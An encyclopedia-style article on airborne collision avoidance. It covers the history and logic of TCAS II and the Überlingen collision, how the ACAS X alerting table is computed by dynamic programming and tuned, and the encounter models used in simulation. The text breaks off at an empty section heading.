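# International standardization of the ACAS X airborne collision avoidance system

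## Airborne collision avoidance before ACAS X

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of onboard systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and give instructions for avoiding it. Its alerts come from a table that engineers computed by optimization, whereas the established system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II), uses handwritten rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, added the airliner version, ACAS Xa, to its standards in 2022, and the European Union wrote it into law in 2025. Separately, researchers compressed the table from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, into neural networks. These networks are not part of ACAS Xa, but they became a standard test case for proving properties of learned controllers.

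Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection in the air. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier layers. Airspace design and flight planning keep traffic apart, for instance by putting eastbound and westbound flights at different altitudes. Air traffic controllers then give instructions or, where there are no controllers, pilots watch for other aircraft themselves. An onboard system is needed in the final minute before a possible collision, when these layers have failed, and it works independently of the ground. ICAO classes systems that give pilots vertical avoidance instructions as ACAS II. This category includes TCAS II version 7.1, the current version, and ACAS Xa.

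Accidents drove the adoption of these systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces this history in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for a workable device, and one over San Diego in 1978 sped it up. After a third, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS II on larger passenger aircraft in American airspace. ICAO's worldwide requirement took effect in 2003, after a Saudi Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 collided in 1996.

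### Detecting other aircraft

TCAS II depends on the transponder, a radio that replies when a ground radar interrogates it. The TCAS II unit also sends interrogations, at 1030 MHz, and nearby transponders reply at 1090 MHz. The unit calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and estimates a rough bearing with a directional antenna. The reply normally contains the aircraft's altitude, in steps of 25 or 100 feet. Modern "Mode S" transponders also transmit a unique address every second, so the unit can interrogate each aircraft individually, about every five seconds while it is far away and every second as it gets closer. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS II can issue a warning about that aircraft but not an avoidance instruction.

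With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), each aircraft works out its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it without being interrogated. This reduces the load on radio frequencies that collision avoidance shares with ground radar, but the receiving aircraft then relies on a position calculated by the other aircraft's equipment. Some TCAS II units therefore use the broadcasts only for traffic that is not yet a threat, and check them by interrogation once a minute, or every ten seconds if the other aircraft is near in either range or altitude. When it is near in both, the unit switches to interrogation every second. According to the FAA, the designers chose these criteria so that every advisory would be based on interrogation.

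### Advisories and coordination

The crew can receive two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) warns that another aircraft is near, so the pilots look for it and prepare to manoeuvre, but it does not instruct them to do so. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs them to manoeuvre or to keep to a range of vertical speeds. "Climb, climb" is an RA, and so is an instruction to a level aircraft not to descend. TCAS II gives only vertical RAs, because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally and can stay on their route while climbing or descending. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. If the RA contradicts the controller's instruction, American guidance is to follow the RA.

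Two TCAS II units coordinate over the Mode S link so that they do not send both aircraft in the same vertical direction. Usually one unit declares the other aircraft a threat slightly earlier, selects a direction, up or down, and transmits a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction. The second unit then selects the strength of its own advisory within that restriction. Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment, in which case the aircraft with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice. The units repeat their messages every second while the RA lasts.

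### An encounter under the rules of TCAS II

The central quantity in TCAS II is tau, an estimate of the time left. There is one for range and one for altitude, both in seconds:

range tau = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

vertical tau = 60 × altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

The system issues an alert only if the range tau falls below a threshold and either the vertical tau is below the same threshold or the altitude difference is within a fixed limit. The thresholds increase with altitude, as the FAA's figures show. The last column gives the vertical separation that the logic is designed to achieve at the closest point of approach.

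| Own altitude (feet) | TA threshold (seconds) | RA threshold (seconds) | Separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

Below about 1,000 feet above the ground there are no RAs.

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 8,000 feet and another approaches head-on, descending at 1,200 feet per minute, with a closing speed of 480 knots. When they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, the range tau falls to 40 seconds. The intruder is then 700 feet higher, so the vertical tau is 35 seconds, and the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". Fifteen seconds later the intruder is 3.3 nautical miles away and 400 feet higher. The range tau is now 25 seconds and the vertical tau is 20 seconds, which meets the conditions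 for an RA.

The logic extends the intruder's path in a straight line, which puts the intruder 100 feet below the airliner's current altitude at the closest point. It then projects a standard climb and descent for the airliner, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, pulls up or pushes down at a quarter g, and then holds 1,500 feet per minute. Either manoeuvre moves the airliner about 460 feet in the time available, so climbing would leave about 560 feet between the aircraft and descending only 360.

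The basic rule is to choose the direction that gives more separation, which here is a climb. But a climb would take the airliner through the intruder's altitude, and another rule gives priority to the direction that avoids such a crossing, provided it gives the required separation. At this altitude the requirement is 350 feet, which a descent just meets. The logic then selects the weakest advisory that still gives 350 feet. An instruction not to climb would give only 100 feet, so the crew hears "Descend, descend". If the intruder then descends more steeply, the logic can strengthen the RA to a descent of 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it to a climb.

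When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the closing speed is so small that tau stays large even as the two come dangerously close. The designers therefore added a minimum distance that triggers the alert at any closing speed. TCAS II has many more heuristic rules and parameters for handling poor tracks and for strengthening, weakening and reversing advisories, which is why Katz and colleagues call their own outline of the system simplified.

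### Measuring safety

Midair collisions are too rare to show how well a collision avoidance system works. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at one per 100 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues now put it at one per 650 million, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. At that rate, a trial across the whole fleet would take almost nine years, on average, to record one collision.

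Engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation instead. An NMAC is a passage of two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

A lower risk ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference. The numerator counts both the NMACs that the system failed to prevent and those it caused by moving an aircraft that would have passed safely. As a hypothetical example, if 100 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system, and with it 7 of them still do and 2 harmless encounters become NMACs, the risk ratio is (7 + 2)/100, or 0.09. The FAA reports a similar result for TCAS II, which induces some NMACs but reduces the total to under a tenth of what it would be without the system. This figure assumes that pilots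 respond roughly as the logic expects, which they do not always do.

### Überlingen and version 7.1

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS II version 7.0. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both crews received a TA fifty seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich, who was working two stations alone, told the Tupolev to descend. Just as that transmission ended, the Tupolev received an RA to climb and the Boeing received an RA to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their RA. Both aircraft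 descended, both received advisories to manoeuvre harder, and they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the first RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The alert logic had therefore worked as designed. The BFU identified the immediate causes as the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to follow it. It also found that ICAO's published procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a pilot should do when an RA conflicts with a controller's instruction.

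The logic nevertheless had a defect. Version 7.0 could reverse an RA, and telling the Boeing to climb would have resolved the conflict. But a reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and two aircraft descending almost together did not meet this condition. The designers had included it to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. EUROCONTROL simulated a modification that engineers had developed before the accident and found that it would have produced a reversal with enough separation, if the Boeing's crew had followed the new RA.

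Monitoring of version 7.0 in Europe revealed a second problem. The RA "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022) reports that pilots increased it in many recorded cases. Version 7.1 replaced this RA with "Level off, level off", which requires a vertical speed of zero. It also added logic that reverses an aircraft's RA when it detects that the other aircraft is not complying with its own RA, or is unequipped and moving the same way.

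The standards bodies approved version 7.1 in 2008, six years after Überlingen, and the FAA expected the first units in service in 2010 or 2011. The new level-off advisory required a stronger manoeuvre than many of the old advisories, so the FAA predicted a modest increase in departures from assigned altitudes and more unexpected level-offs for controllers to handle. SKYbrary, by contrast, presents the change as a way to reduce altitude deviations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the FAA also expected smaller deviations once an RA weakens.

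### Unnecessary alerts and slow revision

Many RAs concern aircraft that were never going to collide. For example, the traffic above the same airliner at 8,000 feet might be descending at 3,000 feet per minute with a clearance to stop at 9,000. When it is 1,250 feet above the airliner, the vertical tau is 25 seconds. If the range tau is also low enough, the conditions for an RA are met, although the other crew is about to level off at the proper distance. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that ACAS II takes no account of controllers' clearances or the flight management system, so the logic has no information about the planned level-off. Version 7.0 can delay the RA by up to five seconds in case the traffic levels off. The other remedy has been guidance to pilots to keep their vertical speed below 1,500 feet per minute in the last 2,000 feet before an assigned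 altitude. Visual approaches to closely spaced parallel runways also regularly cause unwanted alerts, because aircraft there deliberately fly within the distances that trigger an RA.

Shorter warning times would remove some of these alerts and some of the protection with them. Engineers also cannot easily adjust one part of the logic. Katz and colleagues describe TCAS II as a large body of if-then statements in which changing any rule or parameter can have far-reaching and unpredictable effects on collision risk and alert rate, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. Its design also reflects the aircraft and traffic densities of the 1990s. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where much of the work on ACAS X took place, argued that planned changes to the airspace would require modifying TCAS substantially, and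 proposed rethinking the engineering instead. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Manual (Doc 9863)* (2021) anticipates fewer nuisance alerts from this new approach at existing levels of safety.

### The bodies that set the rules, and the ACAS X family

Several organisations have to agree before a new system flies. ICAO writes the Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), the technical rules in the annexes to the Chicago Convention. Its Surveillance Panel develops the provisions on collision avoidance and its Council adopts them, as ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* records for ACAS X. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, jointly write the detailed equipment specifications, called minimum operational performance standards (MOPS). EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) has one volume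 of performance requirements and another that describes the algorithms, at a level that leaves manufacturers free to choose the software and hardware. Regulators then approve the equipment, the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The European Commission also sets by regulation which systems aircraft must carry in the EU.

ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, interrogates transponders as TCAS II does and selects from the same set of vertical advisories. ACAS Xo is a function of Xa equipment that adds modes for special operations such as parallel approaches. ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. ACAS sXu does the same for small unmanned aircraft. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists ACAS Xr as the version for helicopters and urban air mobility,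 while Katz and colleagues count it among the unmanned versions. When EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* appeared in April 2025, Xa and Xo were the only versions approved for European airspace.

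## How the ACAS X alerting table is computed

TCAS II projects each aircraft along a single straight path and depends on extra rules for cases in which an aircraft leaves that path. A system that guarded against the worst manoeuvre the other aircraft might make would alert far too often. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an intermediate approach that considers all the paths the aircraft might follow and weights each by its probability. The approach came from *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010). The first version could not change an advisory after issuing it, but the 2011 prototype could. That prototype had fewer advisories than today's ACAS Xa, and engineers have since changed its numerical penalties many times, but the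 method is the same.

### States, actions, probabilities and costs

The method treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions over time. At each step, the situation is in some state and the system selects an action. Each possible next state has a known probability, and the step may incur a cost. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

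In the prototype a step lasts one second, and five variables make up the state.

| Variable | Values on the grid | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Time to closest horizontal approach (τ) | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
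| Advisory in force, with seconds until the pilot responds | one value for each combination | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states. Each additional variable would multiply that total, so the designers reduced the horizontal geometry to a single variable, τ. They had to include the previous advisory and a countdown to the pilot's response in the state, because whether an aircraft is about to descend depends on what its pilot heard three seconds ago.

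The actions are the advisories. When no advisory is in force, the prototype can issue none or advise a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Once it has issued an advisory, it can end it, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories for ACAS X itself, in addition to "clear of conflict", which is the output when no action is necessary.

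The transition probabilities describe how the aircraft move. While a pilot is not following an advisory, the aircraft's vertical acceleration varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. In the basic model, a pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds with a quarter-g manoeuvre, and to later ones after three seconds with a third-of-a-g manoeuvre. The computer represents the random accelerations by five cases: neither aircraft accelerates (probability 1/3), or one of the two accelerates up or down by one standard deviation (four cases, each with probability 1/6). Each case leads to one new situation, which usually falls between grid points, so the computer divides the case's probability among the surrounding points. For example, if the new relative altitude is 230 feet, 70% of the probability goes to 200 feet and 30% to 300 feet.

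The costs express what the designers want from the system.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward that makes it worthwhile to end an RA once the danger has passed. Otherwise, only the relative sizes of the costs matter. With these costs, if there were no later chance to alert, an alert would be worth issuing only if it lowered the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe the choice of values as somewhat arbitrary. They did not derive them from accident data or from an estimate of what an alert costs an airline, and in several later experiments they cut the alert cost to 0.001.

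### Working backwards from the closest approach

The best action in a state is the one with the lowest expected total cost, counting this second and everything after it. The cost of waiting, however, depends on what the system will do later. Dynamic programming gets round this by starting at the end. When no time is left, the cost of a state is plain: J₀(s) is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, and 0 if they are not. For a state with k seconds left, the Bellman equation gives the cost:

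Jₖ(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ one second later, and the sum runs over all possible states s′. The computer first evaluates the expression in brackets for every available advisory in every state with one second left. It uses those results to evaluate the states with two seconds left, and so on up to forty seconds. For each state it stores the value of every advisory, not only the lowest, and these stored values are the lookup table.

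Each calculation covers only the next second, but Jₖ₋₁ already summarizes everything that can happen afterward, so the result accounts for every path to the closest approach. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* reports that there are more such paths than particles in the universe, but that an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 could finish the optimization in about ten minutes.

### Why the alerts come late

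A toy example with two decisions shows how this calculation affects the timing of alerts. The penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert. Suppose the aircraft are in a close state with one step left, where the chance of an NMAC is 5% if the system waits and 2% if it alerts.

waiting: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

alerting: 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.03

Alerting has the lower cost, so the cost of the close state is 0.03. One step earlier, the aircraft are further apart. If the system waits, the aircraft reach the close state with probability 0.1 and otherwise pass safely at zero cost. If it alerts instead, a 0.1% chance of an NMAC remains.

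waiting: 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003

alerting: 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011

The system waits to alert because the calculation accounts for the option of alerting later if the danger turns out to be real. This makes optimal alerts fewer and later. In nine encounters out of ten the system never alerts, and in the tenth it alerts one step later.

However, waiting doubles the probability of an NMAC in this example, from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost assigned to an alert. At an alert cost of 0.001, the value used in the later experiments, the expected cost would be 0.002 for alerting at once and 0.0021 for waiting, so the first alert would come immediately. The alerting policy is optimal only for the chosen costs and the assumed probabilities.

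Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found the same preference for waiting when they plotted the optimal advisory against relative altitude and τ. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the prototype alerts later than when they are slightly further apart vertically. It waits because it is not yet clear whether the intruder will end up above or below, and an early advisory might have to be reversed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* reports that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the TCAS logic has no similar delay.

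The plots also show an artifact of the model. In the basic version, the prototype issues no first advisory in the last five seconds, because the model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. An alert after that point would incur a penalty and could not help. Once the designers allowed for some pilots responding sooner, alerts in those last seconds became worthwhile.

One simulated encounter shows how the prototype uses the stored costs to choose an advisory. An intruder approached head-on from slightly below, climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. Fifteen seconds into the encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory, so the prototype issued the descend advisory. Of the 0.012, 0.01 was for the alert itself and 0.002 was for the remaining risk and any later changes of advisory. In the same encounter,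 TCAS II alerted eleven seconds earlier with a climb advisory, which it then had to reverse. The prototype's later alert gave greater separation, but this is a single case that the designers selected as an illustration.

### Turning aircraft and variable pilots

The five-variable model assumes that the aircraft approach head-on and that neither turns, so τ is known exactly. Real aircraft turn, and many that seem to be converging will pass at a safe distance to one side. Adding the horizontal positions and speeds to the state would have made the table enormous. Instead, the designers solved the vertical and horizontal parts of the problem separately, which they could do because a vertical advisory does not change the horizontal motion.

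The first part is the table described above, with a set of costs for every number of seconds remaining. For the second part, the computer works out how likely it is that the intruder will first come within 500 feet horizontally after one second, two seconds, and so on. This depends on the range, the relative speed and the angle between the relative motion and the line joining the aircraft. During flight, the system combines the two:

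expected cost of a = Σ D(k) × Jₖ(s, a)

D(k) is the probability that the horizontal approach happens in k seconds, and one more term gives the probability that it does not happen within the 40-second horizon. In one simulated encounter, dividing the range by the closing speed gave a τ of about 22 seconds, but the full calculation gave a roughly 40% probability that the approach would not happen within the horizon. An aircraft that is likely to pass wide therefore adds less to the expected cost, which makes an alert less likely.

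Slow overtaking needs separate treatment, as it did in TCAS II, because two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks can stay within 500 feet of each other for many seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos added five one-second steps at the end of the calculation so that an advisory could still be worth issuing after the aircraft had come close horizontally.

ACAS Xu reverses this division when it advises turns. Katz and colleagues give the state for its horizontal table as the range, the intruder's bearing, the relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Here τ represents the vertical motion, which a turn does not affect.

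The pilot is the other large source of uncertainty. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that logic optimized for a fixed response can become less safe when pilots respond differently, so they replaced the fixed delay with a probability. A pilot who has not yet reacted to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second, for an average delay of five seconds. For a later advisory, the chance is one in four and the average delay is three seconds. In one version of the model, a pilot who is already descending keeps descending until the reversal to a climb takes effect. The resulting table reverses advisories in more situations, to leave time for the change.

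The system infers whether the pilot is complying from the aircraft's vertical speed. If the aircraft stays level after a "climb" advisory, the system gives more weight to the possibility that the pilot has not reacted, and the expected costs change accordingly. TCAS II needs special rules for such cases. The 2011 models covered pilots who follow an advisory late, continue with an earlier one or ignore it, but not pilots who manoeuvre against it, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. The designers recommended building a better response model from radar recordings.

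### From the table to an advisory

The onboard system repeats the same sequence every second, starting by estimating the state from measurements that contain errors. For the sensor in TCAS II, the designers assumed errors with a standard deviation of 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and altitude reports in steps of 25 feet. The bearing error is the most serious because, at five nautical miles, an error of 10 degrees shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by almost a nautical mile. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous ones, weighting each by its reliability. The result is a set of possible states with a probability for each, called a belief state.

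The system then looks up the costs for each possible state and averages them:

expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s. The difference from using a single best estimate can be decisive. Take the close state of the toy example, where waiting costs 0.05 and alerting 0.03, and suppose that the measurements give it a probability of only 40%. The other 60% belongs to a safe state, where waiting costs nothing and alerting costs 0.01. Going by the more probable state alone, the system would wait. Averaging gives 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 for waiting and 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.018 for alerting, so it alerts.

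This averaging is an approximation known as QMDP. It accounts for uncertainty about the current state but assumes the state will be fully known from the next second onwards. It fails when an action is useful mainly for the information it brings. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to work well for collision avoidance, because climbing or descending hardly improves the measurements.

A possible state rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the system interpolates between the costs of each advisory at nearby grid points. It interpolates costs rather than advisories because there is nothing halfway between "climb" and "descend". For example, if the cost of a climb is 0.020 at a relative altitude of 200 feet and 0.030 at 300 feet, then it is 0.023 at 230 feet. The real calculation interpolates along all the variables at once.

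Before selecting the lowest-cost advisory, ACAS X adds online costs. Katz and colleagues explain that these cover requirements that are hard to build into the MDP, such as avoiding descend advisories near the ground. Including height above the ground in the state would enlarge the table, whereas adding a large cost to every descend advisory at low altitude discourages these advisories without changing the table.

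*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how, for the whole ACAS X family, engineers solve the MDP beforehand and load the resulting values onto the aircraft. The system does not learn during flight. It updates its estimate of the state every second, but the stored costs stay fixed, and two units with the same table and measurements will give the same advisory. To change the behaviour, engineers have to compute another table on the ground and install it. The fixed table also leaves little work for the onboard computer, and the 2011 prototype took less than a millisecond for each decision.

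### Coordination and several intruders

To keep two equipped aircraft from both climbing or both descending, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried computing a joint table that gives a pair of compatible advisories for every state. Each aircraft follows its own half of the pair. This worked with perfect sensors, but with realistic ones the two systems could estimate the situation differently. In one simulated encounter, both aircraft received descend advisories and passed within 15 feet of each other vertically.

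ACAS Xa therefore keeps the coordination messages of TCAS II, which it also needs because the two systems will share the airspace for a long time. The system that receives a restriction adds a very large online cost to every advisory that violates it and selects the lowest-cost advisory from the rest. The table can be computed as if the intruder will not help avoid the collision, which leads to somewhat earlier alerts than a joint table would give.

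The compatible choice is less obvious for turns. Aircraft that meet head-on should turn in the same direction, both left or both right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. ACAS Xu uses a separate table, computed from another MDP, to choose which message to send.

Handling several intruders at once would require several more variables for each additional aircraft, so ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. The simplest method would be to follow the advisory for the nearest intruder, but this can send the aircraft down into a second intruder just below. Adding up the costs has a less obvious fault, which the designers showed with an example encounter. These were the expected costs for two intruders, the second of which was moving away.

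| Advisory | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.001 | 0.00695 | 0.00595 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.001 | 0.00841 | 0.00741 |
| None | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

For each advisory, ACAS X takes the higher of the two intruders' costs, then selects the advisory for which this is lowest, which in this example is a descent. Adding the costs would favor waiting, but it would count the cost of alerting twice, although the crew would hear only one advisory. Using the higher cost is still a compromise, because each cost assumes that the other intruder does not exist. The designers noted that this method can lead an aircraft to pass between two intruders.

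### Tuning the costs

The optimization finds the best table for a given set of costs, which people must choose. A first guide is a curve that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos drew by varying the alert cost from 0 to 1 and simulating each resulting table. Raising the cost reduces alerts but increases NMACs. Designers can use the curve to find the alert cost that meets their required level of safety with the fewest alerts.

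This is not enough to make a system that pilots will accept. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team went through nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. For each version, they simulated millions of encounters from a statistical model to measure safety. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded around busy American airports, to see how often the logic would disturb normal traffic. The team then ranked the weaknesses by importance, worked out which costs were responsible, changed those costs and computed a new table.

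The first version showed that people needed to review the results. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter, a crew would have heard the instructions reversed ten times in 21 seconds, and the system still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite.

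The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS II overall but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight more than instructions to level off. No existing penalty reflected that difference, so the team added one that grew with the gap between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the speed in the advisory. The team also raised the general penalty for alerting. Later versions replaced many of the climbs and descents with level-offs or with instructions that required no change.

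The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS II on every measure. The ninth version did so on almost all of them, but it strengthened its advisories 6% more often. Holland and colleagues attribute this to the preference for the mildest advisory expected to suffice, which sometimes proves too weak. The team presumably judged this trade-off worthwhile, which it could not have determined by optimization. Engineers have since automated part of the search. Katz and colleagues mention surrogate models, which predict simulation results with little enough computation that engineers can try many combinations of costs.

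### Whether people can review a table

An engineer can read the rules of TCAS II line by line and ask what each one is for, but can't review a table of millions of numbers this way. No entry can be judged right or wrong on its own, and an error of principle would be spread over thousands of them. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos concede that the table "is not directly informative to a human", but say that people must still be able to understand and anticipate what a safety-critical system will do.

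The developers propose shifting the review to the table's inputs, which are a model of aircraft and pilots and a list of costs. These are short enough to read, and specialists can debate whether pilots really take five seconds on average to respond, or whether a reversal is worse than a strengthening. The 2011 report says the whole development community should vet the model thoroughly. Holland and colleagues likewise describe choosing models and costs as replacing the work of writing and revising pseudocode, the informal program text that specifies TCAS II.

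Reviewers can also examine the table itself by plotting the advisory it selects, one slice of the state space at a time. Because the model is an MDP, a computer can also calculate the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states, which took eight seconds in 2011. The designers estimated that ordinary simulation would have taken 17 years, even at one minute per state. Reviewers can then look for regions where the logic performs badly. The results only show how the table performs under the model used for the check, which can differ from the model used to compute the table.

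Manufacturers also benefit because they have less software to write. For TCAS II, they had to translate pseudocode into their own software and could introduce an error at each step. The ACAS X standard supplies the cost tables and an implementation in the programming language Julia, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020).

The reply's comparison with TCAS II is persuasive, because readable rules did not make that system predictable. Anyone could read the condition that prevented a reversal at Überlingen, but its effect in that encounter was much harder to foresee.

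A sound model and sensible costs are good reasons to expect a good table, but the behaviour of the complete system still has to be tested. The costs behind the ten reversals in 21 seconds were open to inspection, yet the team discovered the problem by running the table. Some of the remedies are also effectively rules, since an infinite cost on a second reversal prohibits it. Reviewers have to check the online costs separately because they lie outside the optimization, as do the heuristics that *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* mentions alongside the table. They also have to check the approximations in the grid and in the treatment of sensor errors.

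## What simulated encounters show about ACAS Xa

Engineers compare ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 by simulating both systems in the same close encounters. The main comparison for Europe is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

Recordings of real flights contain too few near misses to measure small changes in the risk ratio. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro et al., 2022) estimates that measuring such a change takes about 1,000 mid-air collisions. Simulating whole flights at ten times real speed until that many occurred would take around a thousand years. Engineers therefore use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close, from which a computer can generate as many encounters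 as needed.

### Building and sampling an encounter model

The European model started from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data covering nine countries, recorded in 2015 and 2016 and on one day in 2018. A coarse filter picked out about 1.6 million encounters. Dean and colleagues then removed cases that were not real conflicts, such as military aircraft flying close together on purpose, or a single aircraft that the radar had recorded as two. If a transponder message showed that a crew had received an RA, an algorithm removed the crew's response from the track so that the model would not reproduce paths that TCAS II had already made safer.

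One part of the model describes the moment of closest approach. Its variables include the vertical and horizontal distance between the aircraft, their altitude, the angle at which they meet, and the speed, vertical speed and turn rate of each. The team divided each variable into ranges and counted the recorded encounters in each range. In one table, 15,765 encounters had a horizontal distance of 2 to 3 nautical miles and a vertical distance of about 1,450 to 1,950 feet. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, links these tables, so the model does not need a count for every combination of all the variables.

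The other part describes how the aircraft's motion changes from one second to the next. It is a Markov model, like the one behind the ACAS X table, but its probabilities come from radar data. They depend partly on how far the aircraft is from a standard assigned altitude, because aircraft slow their climb or descent as they approach one.

To generate an encounter, the computer draws the conditions at closest approach at random, with probabilities proportional to the counts. It then works back about a minute and forward about ten seconds from that point, in one-second steps. Starting from the closest approach lets engineers choose the miss distances they want to study.

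Even 12 million flight hours contain few encounters that almost ended in a collision, so the team assumed that when two aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other, only luck had kept them more than 500 feet apart horizontally. They adjusted all such encounters so that the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Because vertical manoeuvres hardly affect horizontal distance, every encounter in this "safety" version can become an NMAC. The version EUROCONTROL used drew on 22,876 recorded encounters. A second version, for studying unnecessary alerts, allows horizontal distances of up to five nautical miles and drew on 191,114.

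Engineers can also generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. In a version of the model for unmanned aircraft, Dean and colleagues made the closest encounters a thousand times as frequent, so they counted each NMAC in those encounters as a thousandth of an NMAC.

Specialists inspected samples of the generated encounters, and two outside organisations, Egis Avia in France and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, ran them on their own simulators. Lincoln Laboratory's comments led the team to correct the proportion of aircraft with excessive vertical speeds. One known flaw remained: aircraft in the model level off less often than real ones do, and level-offs cause many RAs.

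### How many NMACs a comparison needs

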